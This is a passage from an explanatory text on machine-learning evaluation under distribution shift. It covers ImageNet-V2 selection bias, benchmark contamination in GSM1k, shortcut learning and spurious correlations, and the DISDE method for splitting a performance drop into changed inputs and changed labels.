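Clicks from ten workers are a similarly noisy measure of how easy a picture is to recognise. The Flickr pool contained many pictures that people find hard to recognise, whereas ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. If a Flickr picture and an ImageNet picture both got eight clicks out of ten, the Flickr picture was more likely to be a hard one that had scored well by chance. The matched Flickr pictures were therefore harder, on average, than the ImageNet pictures with the same score.

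Engstrom and colleagues calculate the size of this effect in a simplified model. Let s be a picture's true selection frequency, which only an unlimited number of workers could reveal, and n the number of workers who actually see it. In the Flickr pool, s follows a Beta(α, β) distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with mean α/(α + β). In ImageNet it follows Beta(α + 1, β), a similar curve with more weight on high values. After matching on the observed frequencies, the true frequencies in the new set follow a mixture of the two:

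n/(n + α + β) · p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · p_Flickr(s)

This happens because, in this model, matching accepts a picture with k clicks at a rate proportional to α + k. A picture with true frequency s gets ns clicks on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to α + ns. The ns term filters the pool exactly as intended, but the constant α admits pictures regardless of how hard they are.

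With n = 10 and α = β = 2, 4/14, or 29%, of the weight stays on the unfiltered pool. The average true frequency in the new set is then 0.57, compared with 0.60 in ImageNet. Using forty workers per picture would reduce the unfiltered pool's share to 9%, but no finite number of workers would remove it.

To check whether this had happened in ImageNet-V2, Engstrom and colleagues took its images and a sample of the originals and showed each one to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and admitted only those with good records, but in the first study the new images had the higher average. The first study's data also suggest the same problem, because the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues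 repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten.

They then estimated how models would score on ImageNet-V2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the originals. Reweighting the images by the new workers' clicks cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Estimates from 40 workers are still noisy, so this correction is too small. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and an explicit statistical model of the noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5.

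About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore come from the difference in selection frequency. They are part of the distribution gap and reflect real errors on harder images. But they result from an accident in how the new set was built, so they are of little use for predicting the loss on new photographs as good as the old ones. Engstrom and colleagues cannot divide the remaining 3.6 points between tuning and other changes in the images. They suspect that some of it is further selection bias, partly because the original images have passed two rounds of selection by workers and the new ones only one.

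The correction also weakens the argument against tuning. The slope for ImageNet falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 in the original analysis to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that gains on the old images became larger gains on the new ones. With a slope of 0.92, the low end of that range, a gain of 20 points on the old test set would correspond to 18.4 points on the new one, so the adaptivity gap could have grown by up to 1.6 points. Tuning still can't account for most of the original drop unless its effect was about the same for all models.

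### Later explanations of the ImageNet drop

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) accepts that the selection bias explains the discrepancy. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) warns of the same bias in its own measurements. An ImageNet picture has already passed one filter, so a low score on the second measurement is more likely to be due to chance than to a bad picture.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the drop to scoring. An image of a desk may also show a laptop and a mug, but the usual score accepts only one label. They report that about 48% of ImageNet-V2 images have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the original images. Across 315 models, the drop was roughly 6 to 14 points when only one label was accepted. When any valid label counted, it was 0 to 11 points,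 and less than one point for 78 of the models.

This comparison has a weakness, because different teams labeled the two sets using different procedures. If the team labeling the new set accepted more labels as valid, scores on that set would rise and the drop would shrink. Shankar and colleagues had the same people review both sets. Anzaku and colleagues report that this review found multiple valid labels for 30.0% of 1,000 sampled original images and 34.4% of 1,000 sampled new ones, a far smaller difference. With Shankar and colleagues' labels, the drop was still 5 to 8 points, so the near-zero drops are hard to trust without labels from one procedure.

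A new test set made by the old procedure also can't reveal tuning to the procedure itself. *Are we done with ImageNet?* kept the original images but collected new labels with a more robust method. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on these labels than on the original ones, so researchers may have been choosing models that reproduce peculiarities of ImageNet's labelling. Those models would also have an advantage on ImageNet-V2, because Recht and colleagues carefully repeated the original labelling procedure.

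### Test questions in the training data

A language model's training data may include the test questions and answers, because developers gather much of the text from the web, where many benchmarks are available. This is called benchmark contamination. It inflates the adaptivity gap far more directly than the leak in image classifiers, where information about the test set reaches the model through its developers' choices.

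In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the approach of Recht and colleagues to GSM8k, a set of 8,500 arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They paid people to write a new set, GSM1k, without help from any language model. The writers saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones that took a specified number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of them, chosen so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because language models do worse with large numbers.

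Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways that the new problems were no harder. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both. These checks rule out a large difference in difficulty, but not one of a few points. The number of problems people solved varied by about one from person to person, and the two models are so weak at arithmetic that harder problems could barely lower their scores.

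The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and several Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. A harder test set should lower the scores of similarly able models by similar amounts, so the differences between families suggest that the drops came from how developers trained or chose particular models. The affected models had not merely memorised answers, since Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

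Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation. A language model tends to assign a higher probability to text from its training data, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k test questions. Models with higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper also gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would be a much stronger relation.) But the Llemma models showed hardly any drop, even though they assigned high probabilities to the test questions and their developers had found a few GSM8k problems in the training data. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on mathematics, had one of the largest drops despite assigning the questions a fairly low probability.

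Contamination is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on data very similar to GSM8k, or chose final model versions by GSM8k score, which is ordinary test-set tuning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise concludes that the GSM1k results are consistent with exposure but don't separate contamination from the other explanations.

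### Telling memorised items from a harder test set

Later studies have reused GSM1k or altered GSM8k, and it is easy to read too much into their results. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the SDAR-Chat models score 2 to 7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k and attributes this to "fragile memorization", but a slightly harder test set could also produce a small drop in every model of one family. GSM1k is also a less reliable comparison than it was, because Zhang and colleagues had committed to releasing it by June 2025. A model trained after a release could show no drop because its training data contained both sets.

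*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses GSM-Symbolic, which keeps the structure of GSM8k problems but changes the names and numbers, and so mostly avoids differences in difficulty. The study tested three open models, each with and without writing out its reasoning, and all six scores changed by less than 10 points. Writing out the reasoning helped about as much as on GSM8k (65.4 points instead of 68.0 for the smallest Qwen model), so memorised answers don't explain that benefit. But the largest drop on GSM1k was also less than 10 points, so the result doesn't rule out contamination of that size. The test also can't detect whether a model has memorised the steps of a solution and only inserts new values.

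A better way to allow for difficulty is to subtract the drop of a model that can't have seen the old test set:

excess drop = drop of the suspect model − drop of an unexposed model of similar ability

If the suspect model loses 8 points and the unexposed model loses 2, the new problems are probably somewhat harder, and the other 6 points need an explanation such as contamination or tuning. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B were meant to be the unexposed models for GSM1k, but they are far weaker than the models under suspicion. Unexposed models of similar ability become harder to find as a benchmark ages. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing models whose training data ends at different dates, on questions that stayed private until publication. Newer models are usually better anyway, so higher scores from models trained after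 publication point to contamination only if the increase is larger than those models' results on other benchmarks would predict.

Researchers can also test for memorisation without a second test set. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill in missing parts of multiple-choice questions that they couldn't work out from the rest. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests that recent frontier models remember some benchmark items, though the study's authors suspect that patterns in the questions also help with guessing. The result doesn't show how much memory raises the models' scores, because a model can remember a question that it would have answered correctly anyway, as the Llemma models perhaps did.

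*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) looked for traces of memorisation in models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes while processing a text. One result initially seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but not after Braun accounted for the uncertainty in a correction the method relies on (p = 0.0745). The method detected no contamination even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated.

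By Braun's standard, two sets of questions are comparable if someone who sees only the text of a question cannot tell which set it came from. Questions written after a model's training ended do not meet this standard, because topics and wording change over time. A commissioned copy of a test set, such as GSM1k, meets it approximately if its makers matched everything that matters. The only way to meet it exactly is to divide one pool of questions at random before training and withhold half.

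Recht and colleagues wanted a randomly chosen part of the original test set that had stayed hidden for years, but they knew of none for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The team with the news classifier could still create one for its next model by hiding a random half of its test articles before anyone looks at a score. Both halves come from the same distribution, so harder articles or different labelling can't cause a systematic difference between their scores. If the new model scores 92% on the half in use and 90% on the hidden half, the best estimate is that tuning and contamination have added 2 points to the first score, subject to sampling error. Any further drop on the forum posts would have to come from the posts themselves.

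## How a model scores well in-domain and fails elsewhere

Suppose the hidden half of the test articles confirms that the classifier is right on about 92% of fresh news. It can still do badly on forum posts, because its news score is an average that weights each kind of article by how often it occurs in the news. A model can fail on nearly everything that is rare in the news with little effect on its score. The forum may contain more of what the model handles badly, lack a cue that the model depended on, or require an ability that no news article required.

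### Rare phenomena and missing abilities

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of the news articles are sarcastic, and that the classifier is right on 30% of these and 93% of the others. Its accuracy on news is 0.98 × 93 + 0.02 × 30 = 91.7%. On the forum, 24% of posts are sarcastic. If the classifier does as well as before on each kind of text, its accuracy there is 0.76 × 93 + 0.24 × 30 = 77.9%. The higher frequency of sarcasm accounts for the whole 14-point drop.

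Image collections can also lack certain combinations of objects. A toaster and a giraffe never appear together in the training images of COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) generated realistic scenes from such never-paired objects and asked people and models to name what they saw. When the main object stood alone, people named it in 98.3% of scenes, and a fine-tuned version of the image model DINOv3 found it in 98.0%. When it appeared among never-paired objects, people still reached 97.3%, but the model fell to 67.0%. Another version of the model, whose training images had extra objects pasted into them, reached 96.0%, so the gap in the training data probably caused the drop. This failure could also count as a shortcut, since a model that recognises toasters partly by the kitchen things around them loses that help when the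 toaster is next to a giraffe.

A missing ability can stay hidden even in a large test set if none of the items require it. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated logic puzzles in English whose proofs combine a chosen number of elementary arguments. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 90% of puzzles with one to three arguments but 65% of those with eight to eleven. GPT-4o fell from 77% to 53%, compared with 33% for guessing. A team that tested R1 only on short proofs would miss its drop on long ones. It is rarely possible to tell from scores alone whether a model lacks an ability or has seen too few examples of the difficult items. Inoculation by fine-tuning, which briefly trains the model on such items, can help distinguish the two.

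### A cue that stops working

The news classifier may have relied on mentions of lawsuits. Suppose nearly all unfavourable news articles mention a lawsuit and nearly all favourable ones don't, so that this cue matches the label in 95% of articles. A rule that follows only the cue is right whenever the cue matches the label, so it scores 95% on news. On a forum where the cue matches half the time, the rule scores 50%. If the cue matches in only 10% of posts, perhaps because these investors mostly mention lawsuits their company has won, the rule scores 10%, far worse than guessing.

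The table compares this rule with a classifier that ignores the cue and is 90% accurate on any test set, and with a mixture that follows the cue on a random 40% of texts and classifies the other 60% by their content.

| Classifier | Cue matches 95% (news) | Cue matches 50% | Cue matches 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the cue | 95 | 50 | 10 |
| Mixture | 92 | 74 | 58 |
| Ignores the cue | 90 | 90 | 90 |

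A team that tunes on news would choose the cue-only rule, which is the worst of the three on either forum. More generally, if the cue matches the label in a share c of examples,

accuracy = c · a₁ + (1 − c) · a₂

where a₁ is the model's accuracy on the examples where cue and label match, and a₂ its accuracy on the rest. With c = 0.95, a model that loses 20 points on the rest loses one point on the development set. With c = 0.10, the same weakness costs 18 points. A larger development set from the same source measures the average more precisely but gives a₂ the same small weight. Tuning on it therefore can't rule out models that fail whenever the cue misleads, and it favours them if the cue gains them slightly more than a point on the other 95% of examples.

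### Why training picks up a cue it could do without

In the table, using the cue helps because a classifier that ignores it gets only 90% on news. It is harder to explain why a classifier would use an imperfect cue when another feature is always right. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, study this problem using the example of cows and camels. The animal's shape always identifies it, while the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches in most training pictures but not all. Earlier explanations assumed that shape was only partly informative, or harder to learn than the background. Nagarajan and colleagues study tasks where neither is true, and still find classifiers that use the background.

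Their first explanation, the geometric skew, concerns hard examples. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that put every training example's sum at least 1 on the correct side of zero. As a training set grows, these weights usually have to grow too, probably because a larger set includes more hard cases, such as cows shaped a little like camels. Most of these hard cases have the usual background, since the pictures with the unusual one are few and include hardly any.

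As an invented example, let cows have positive shape values and camels negative ones, and let grass count as +1 and sand as −1. The hardest cow on grass has a shape value of 0.2, the hardest cow on sand has a value of 1, and the camels mirror the cows. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. With a weight w on shape and v on background, the conditions are

0.2w + v ≥ 1 (cow on grass)

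w − v ≥ 1 (cow on sand)

The smallest weights that satisfy both are w = 5/3 and v = 2/3. Their size, √(w² + v²), is about 1.8 instead of 5, so the max-margin classifier uses the background. It gets every training picture right. But a hard cow on sand, which was not in the training set, scores 0.2 × 5/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so the classifier labels it a camel.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. Let r be the size of the shape-only weights needed for the pictures with the unusual background, divided by the size needed for all pictures (1/5 in the example). The weight on the background then satisfies

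1 − 2√r ≤ v ≤ 1/r − 1

As pictures with the unusual background become rarer, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1, which is enough to change the answer on examples near the decision boundary. If the pictures with the unusual background are as demanding as the whole set, r is 1 and the upper bound is 0.

The other explanation, the statistical skew, applies even when there are no hard cases. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training error. At first all examples count about equally, so each step pushes the background weight in proportion to the average agreement between background and label. If background and label match in a share p of pictures, this average is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, or 0.9 when p is 0.95. Later steps would remove this weight, but they shrink as the classifier fits the training examples better. The background's influence relative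 to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so it takes about a million steps to fall to half its level after a thousand steps.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues used each training image twice, once with an artificial cue that matched its label and once with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching copies until there were ten for every contradicting one. Duplicates can't create new hard cases, yet the networks became more vulnerable to changes in the cue, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Nagarajan and colleagues prove their results only for linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and they expect realistic tasks to add further causes of failure.

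### A hundred models with the same score

When many solutions fit the in-domain data equally well, the one a model learns can depend on chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI (MNLI) 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, which they had not used for training or tuning.

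They then tested the models on HANS, a challenge set that McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick. It targets three shortcuts that models are likely to learn from MNLI, all of which involve inferring entailment from shared words. For each shortcut, HANS includes some pairs where entailment is the right answer and some where it is wrong. A model that follows the shortcut answers entailment every time, so it gets all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong. HANS combines neutral pairs and contradictions under one label, which leaves two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%.

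| Shortcut: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis … | Pair on which it fails | Accuracy where the shortcut works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 93–98% | 5–55% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 98–100% | 1–14% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 96–100% | 3–24% |

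Each range runs from the worst of the 100 models to the best. The spread was even wider on some individual constructions. When the hypothesis only swapped subject and object ("the doctor visited the lawyer", "the lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. Depending on luck, a team that trained BERT once could have concluded that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes word order into account. On passive sentences like the one in the table, however, no model got more than 4% right.

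McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can settle on many different solutions with equally low error, and that small chance differences determine which one a model reaches. The development set contains a few examples on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. Some of these are among the 526 of 9,815 examples that all 100 models got wrong, so they could not help anyone choose a better model.

### Cues from annotators and photographers

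Many shortcuts come from how people make datasets. A crowd worker who has to write a false sentence about a caption can negate something in it, so negation becomes a sign of contradiction. Such traces of the labelling procedure are called annotation artifacts. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" occurs. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, about 59% of the pairs with it are.

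A model doesn't necessarily use every cue in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite sentence pairs so that a cue disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. They measured how much this lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with the cue. Of ten cues, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. Neither used the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though its odds ratio is 10. An edit often removed several cues at once, so each cue's measured effect is an upper bound.

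An artifact can also keep a drop small if both datasets share it. Because the instructions for SNLI and MNLI were so similar, a shortcut learned from one may still work on the other. BERT's small drop from MNLI to SNLI therefore doesn't show that BERT avoided shortcuts. Newer data also contains artifacts. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on word overlap reached an F1 of 57% before filtering. Filtering reduced this to 54% on the normal version and 40% on the hard one.

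Image models often use the background as a cue. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the main object from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and filled in the gap. Six representative models still named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, although there are a thousand classes. They then pasted other objects into these backgrounds. For 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when the pasted object was least similar to the original than when it was most similar. Most of this decline came from nature scenes. In scenes with homes, tools or buildings, accuracy more often rose as the objects became less similar. The decline was steady when similarity was measured with image classifiers, but the curve was different when similarity was measured by distance in a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts.

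### Shortcuts in recent models

Stronger language models seem to depend less on some shortcuts. In the JustLogic puzzles, the solver decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph of premises. True and false statements reuse a sentence from the paragraph, while uncertain ones come from elsewhere. A rule that uses this overlap and the typical phrases of negation scores 71.8%, more than GPT-4o's 65.6%. GPT-5.5 falls from 88.8% overall to 83.2% on the items that the rule gets wrong, while DeepSeek R1 falls from 80.9% to 66.2%. These items might be harder for other reasons, but people did slightly better on them than on the whole set. However, only 18 people took part, with seven questions each.

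Language models can learn to rely heavily on a shortcut in their training data. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on facts, giving each topic its own grammatical pattern. The models completed 92% to 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern but only 40% to 51% in a pattern from another topic. Even when key words were replaced with antonyms, the models gave the original answer at least 90% of the time in the familiar pattern. The researchers deliberately created the link between grammar and topic, so these figures don't show how strong such shortcuts are after ordinary training.

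For vision models, Gairola and colleagues also used real photographs. They measured how typical a pair of objects a and b is by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / (−log p(a, b))

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain a, and p(a, b) the share that contain both. The value is 0 if the objects occur independently and 1 if they always occur together. Models scored 5.4 to 11.0 points lower when an object appeared with atypical companions. More data did not reliably shrink this gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion. Photographs of unusual combinations may differ in other ways too, but the generated scenes, in which people did almost equally well, suggest that those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

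Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for misleading cues in questions about images. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunshine, and the model says it is raining. On 124 such questions, all 15 vision-language models they tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, but they scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The scores were low partly because of how the team chose the questions. They started from 11,225 errors by GPT-4o and kept those where the cue lowered at least one of three models' accuracy by 30 points or more on synthetic images. The results show how badly a shortcut can mislead a model, but not how often this happens.

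Some models also score well on visual benchmarks without seeing the images or videos. GPT-5 answered 57.1% of the questions in the video benchmark MMVU without the video, according to *Watch Before You Answer* (2026). *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, without the images. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of visual understanding, although a model that can answer without a picture may still use it when it is there. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models averaged over 95% on ordinary questions when noise replaced the image, and did much worse on questions about counterintuitive scenes. The second kind of question is therefore a better test of whether a model uses the image.

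### What makes a correlation spurious

Researchers usually call the correlations behind shortcuts "spurious", but they don't agree on what the word means. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. In 126 papers, a correlation was considered spurious because it fails to generalise to new data, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. Other papers used the word for correlations that are harmful or that a person would not use, and many gave more than one reason.

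The two most common criteria, whether a cue is irrelevant to the label and whether it fails on new data, can conflict. Grass is irrelevant to whether an animal is a cow, but using it as a cue causes no drop if the new photographs also show cows in pastures. Conversely, a cue may fail on the forum even though it is relevant to the label, such as a lawsuit when judging whether an article about a company is unfavourable.

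Whether a cue is relevant also depends on what the researcher wants from the task. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet picture labelled "tench" in which a person holds up the fish. The person counts as irrelevant only because ImageNet has no label for people or anglers. Whether a cue generalises depends on which new data the researcher chooses, since no correlation holds in every possible dataset. This matters less when explaining a particular drop, because the two datasets are already fixed and the researcher can count how often the cue matches the label in each.

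A cue that fails on the new data may still be worth keeping for other uses. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on images with misleading cues, it reached 78% on kinds of cues it had not seen in training, but its overall performance fell by 14%.

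## Separating changed inputs from changed labels

A classifier trained on news articles can score lower on forum posts because the posts differ from the articles or because the forum's readers label the same texts by a different standard. These two causes need different remedies.

When only the inputs have changed, the labelled news articles are still correct examples for the forum. The team can retrain on them, giving more weight to those that resemble forum posts. If the forum contains kinds of text that the news lacks, the team also has to label some examples of them. When the relation between inputs and labels has changed, some of the old labels are wrong for the forum, and reweighting can't correct them. The team then needs labels from the forum, or an extra input that makes the relation stable again, such as the product category in the mascara example.

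*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a study of language models that stand in for consumers in market research, illustrates the difference. If a simulated panel has too many young urban shoppers, a company can give them less weight. But changing the weights won't correct the model's answers if it also overstates how willing those shoppers are to buy.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), a method that splits a performance drop into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to changed labels. It needs only enough labelled target examples to test a model, so a team can use it even with too few to train the comparison model that the target drop requires.

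### Comparing errors on shared inputs

Let p(x) and q(x) be the frequencies of input x in the source and target datasets. The conditional risk R_P(x) is the model's average loss on input x with labels from the source, and R_Q(x) is the same with labels from the target. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates. The model gives the same answer to x in both datasets, so R_P(x) and R_Q(x) can differ only if the labels do.

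However, R_P(x) has a value only for inputs that occur in the source. If no news article consists entirely of emoji, the news data can't show how its readers would have labelled one. The two risks are therefore comparable only on inputs that both datasets contain. Cai and colleagues average them over a shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is high where an input is common in both datasets and close to zero where it is rare in either. Other formulas would also do, such as the smaller of p(x) and q(x), and Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend much on the choice.

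Write E_p[R_P] for the average of R_P over source inputs, which is the model's error rate on the source. The error rate on the target is E_q[R_Q]. To get from one to the other, DISDE changes the inputs from p to s, then the labels from source to target, and then the inputs from s to q:

E_q[R_Q] − E_p[R_P] =

(E_s[R_P] − E_p[R_P]) : familiar but harder inputs

\+ (E_s[R_Q] − E_s[R_P]) : changed input-label relation

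\+ (E_q[R_Q] − E_s[R_Q]) : newer inputs

The intermediate averages cancel, so the three terms always add up to the total rise in error. "Newer" inputs include those that occur in the source but are more common in the target, as well as those that never occur in the source.

As an invented example, suppose all text is either formal or informal. News is 80% formal and the forum is 80% informal. With the news labels, a classifier gets 5% of formal and 30% of informal texts wrong. With the forum labels, it gets 10% and 40% wrong. For both types, pq/(p + q) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.16, so the shared distribution is half formal and half informal. The table gives the average error for each combination of inputs and labels.

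| Inputs | Formal | Informal | Error with news labels | Error with forum labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 80% | 20% | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Shared | 50% | 50% | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Forum | 20% | 80% | 25.0% | 34.0% |

Error rises by 24 points, from 10% on news to 34% on the forum. DISDE attributes the first 7.5 points (10% to 17.5%) to familiar but harder inputs, the next 7.5 (17.5% to 25%) to the changed relation between inputs and labels, and the last 9 (25% to 34%) to less familiar inputs.

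The drop in the table can be split in other ways. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a two-part split that changes all the inputs first and then the labels, which here would attribute 15 points to the inputs and 9 to the labels. Changing the labels first would attribute 6 points to the labels and 18 to the inputs. The changed labels lower the score by 10 points on informal texts but only 5 on formal ones, so their share of the drop depends on the mix of formal and informal texts over which it is averaged. No single split is the correct one, so a report of "9 points from changed labels" should state the order of the changes.

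### Estimating the split with a second classifier

The method needs only the ratio of p(x) to q(x). Cai and colleagues estimate it with a domain classifier, which sees an input without its label and predicts which dataset it came from. If it trains on equal numbers from each dataset, the ideal probability for the target is

π(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Multiplying p(x) by π(x) gives p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is the shared distribution before rescaling. So the team weights every news article by π(x) and every forum post by 1 − π(x), and computes the weighted average error in each dataset. In the example, π is 0.2 for formal texts and 0.8 for informal ones. The news articles are an 80:20 mix of formal and informal texts, so after weighting, each type has a total weight of 0.16 and they count equally. The weighted error is 17.5%, as in the table. The same calculation on the forum posts gives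 25%.

A team often has fewer target examples than source examples. If the target makes up a share α of the pooled data, the weight for a source example becomes

π(x) / [(1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x))]

and the weight for a target example has 1 − π(x) on top instead. To find the uncertainty of each term, Cai and colleagues recompute it many times on random resamples of the data. The method works for any score that is an average over examples, such as accuracy, but not directly for F1.

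### Census records and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on performance drops whose cause they knew because they had created it. In one test, they trained a model on West Virginia census records to predict whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. They had left education out of the records. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states. DISDE assigned most of the drop to a changed relation between the records and employment. When they added education to the West Virginia data and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

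In two other cases, they changed the inputs by training on data with too many young people and testing on the general population. The table gives the three terms, in percentage points, for these models and for two models that classify land use from satellite images.

| Model | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed relation | Newer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, without education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
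| Employment, trained only on people up to 25 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Employment, trained on too many people up to 25 | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |
| Satellite images, standard training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 |

The estimates have standard errors of about a point or less, so the largest term in each row is clear. DISDE identified the right kind of change in all three employment cases, but the size of a term doesn't predict how much a remedy will raise accuracy. For the model trained only on young people, adding data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, less than half of the 17-point drop. For the model trained on too many young people, reweighting the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, a gain larger than the drop. In that case, the larger term was the one for newer inputs, which would usually suggest collecting data. Cai and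 colleagues call the boundary between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary.

The two satellite models were trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards, with a different mix of world regions. One had standard training, and the other used DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), a method that also uses unlabelled target images. DANN trains the network so that its features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer, predict the label but not which dataset the image came from. It was no more accurate on the new images than standard training. Applying DISDE to each model's features instead of the raw images showed that this was because DANN reduced the drop from changed inputs from 7.4 points to 1.7, but increased the drop from a changed relation between features and labels from about zero to 5.3.

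Both models were given the same images with the same labels, so the 5.3 points can't come from the labelling. A change in label frequencies can alter the relation between features and labels even when every label is correct. Suppose farms make up 10% of the old images and 30% of the new ones. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, images with some feature values must be farms more often in the new set than in the old one.

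### Too little detail or too little overlap

Whether DISDE attributes a drop to a changed relation therefore depends on how the team describes the inputs. In an earlier example, the news classifier was right on 30% of sarcastic texts and 93% of the others, and sarcasm rose from 2% of texts to 24%. If the description of each text records sarcasm, DISDE assigns 1.3 points of the drop to familiar but harder inputs, 12.5 to newer inputs and none to a changed relation. If the description records only length and topic, and sarcasm is equally common at every length and in every topic, the error rate for each kind of text rises from about 8% to 22%. DISDE then assigns the whole drop to a changed relation, and the team might pay for new guidelines and relabelling when it needed more examples of sarcasm.

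A very detailed description can instead leave the two domains with almost no inputs in common. Forum posts may contain usernames and news articles may contain datelines, so a domain classifier that reads the full text can tell them apart almost perfectly. Suppose it gives 990 of 1,000 forum posts a 99.9% probability of coming from the forum and the other ten a probability of 50%. The weights 1 − π are 0.001 and 0.5, so those ten posts carry 5/5.99, or 83%, of the total weight in the estimate of the changed relation. Cai and colleagues note that the decomposition isn't valid if the domains share no inputs.

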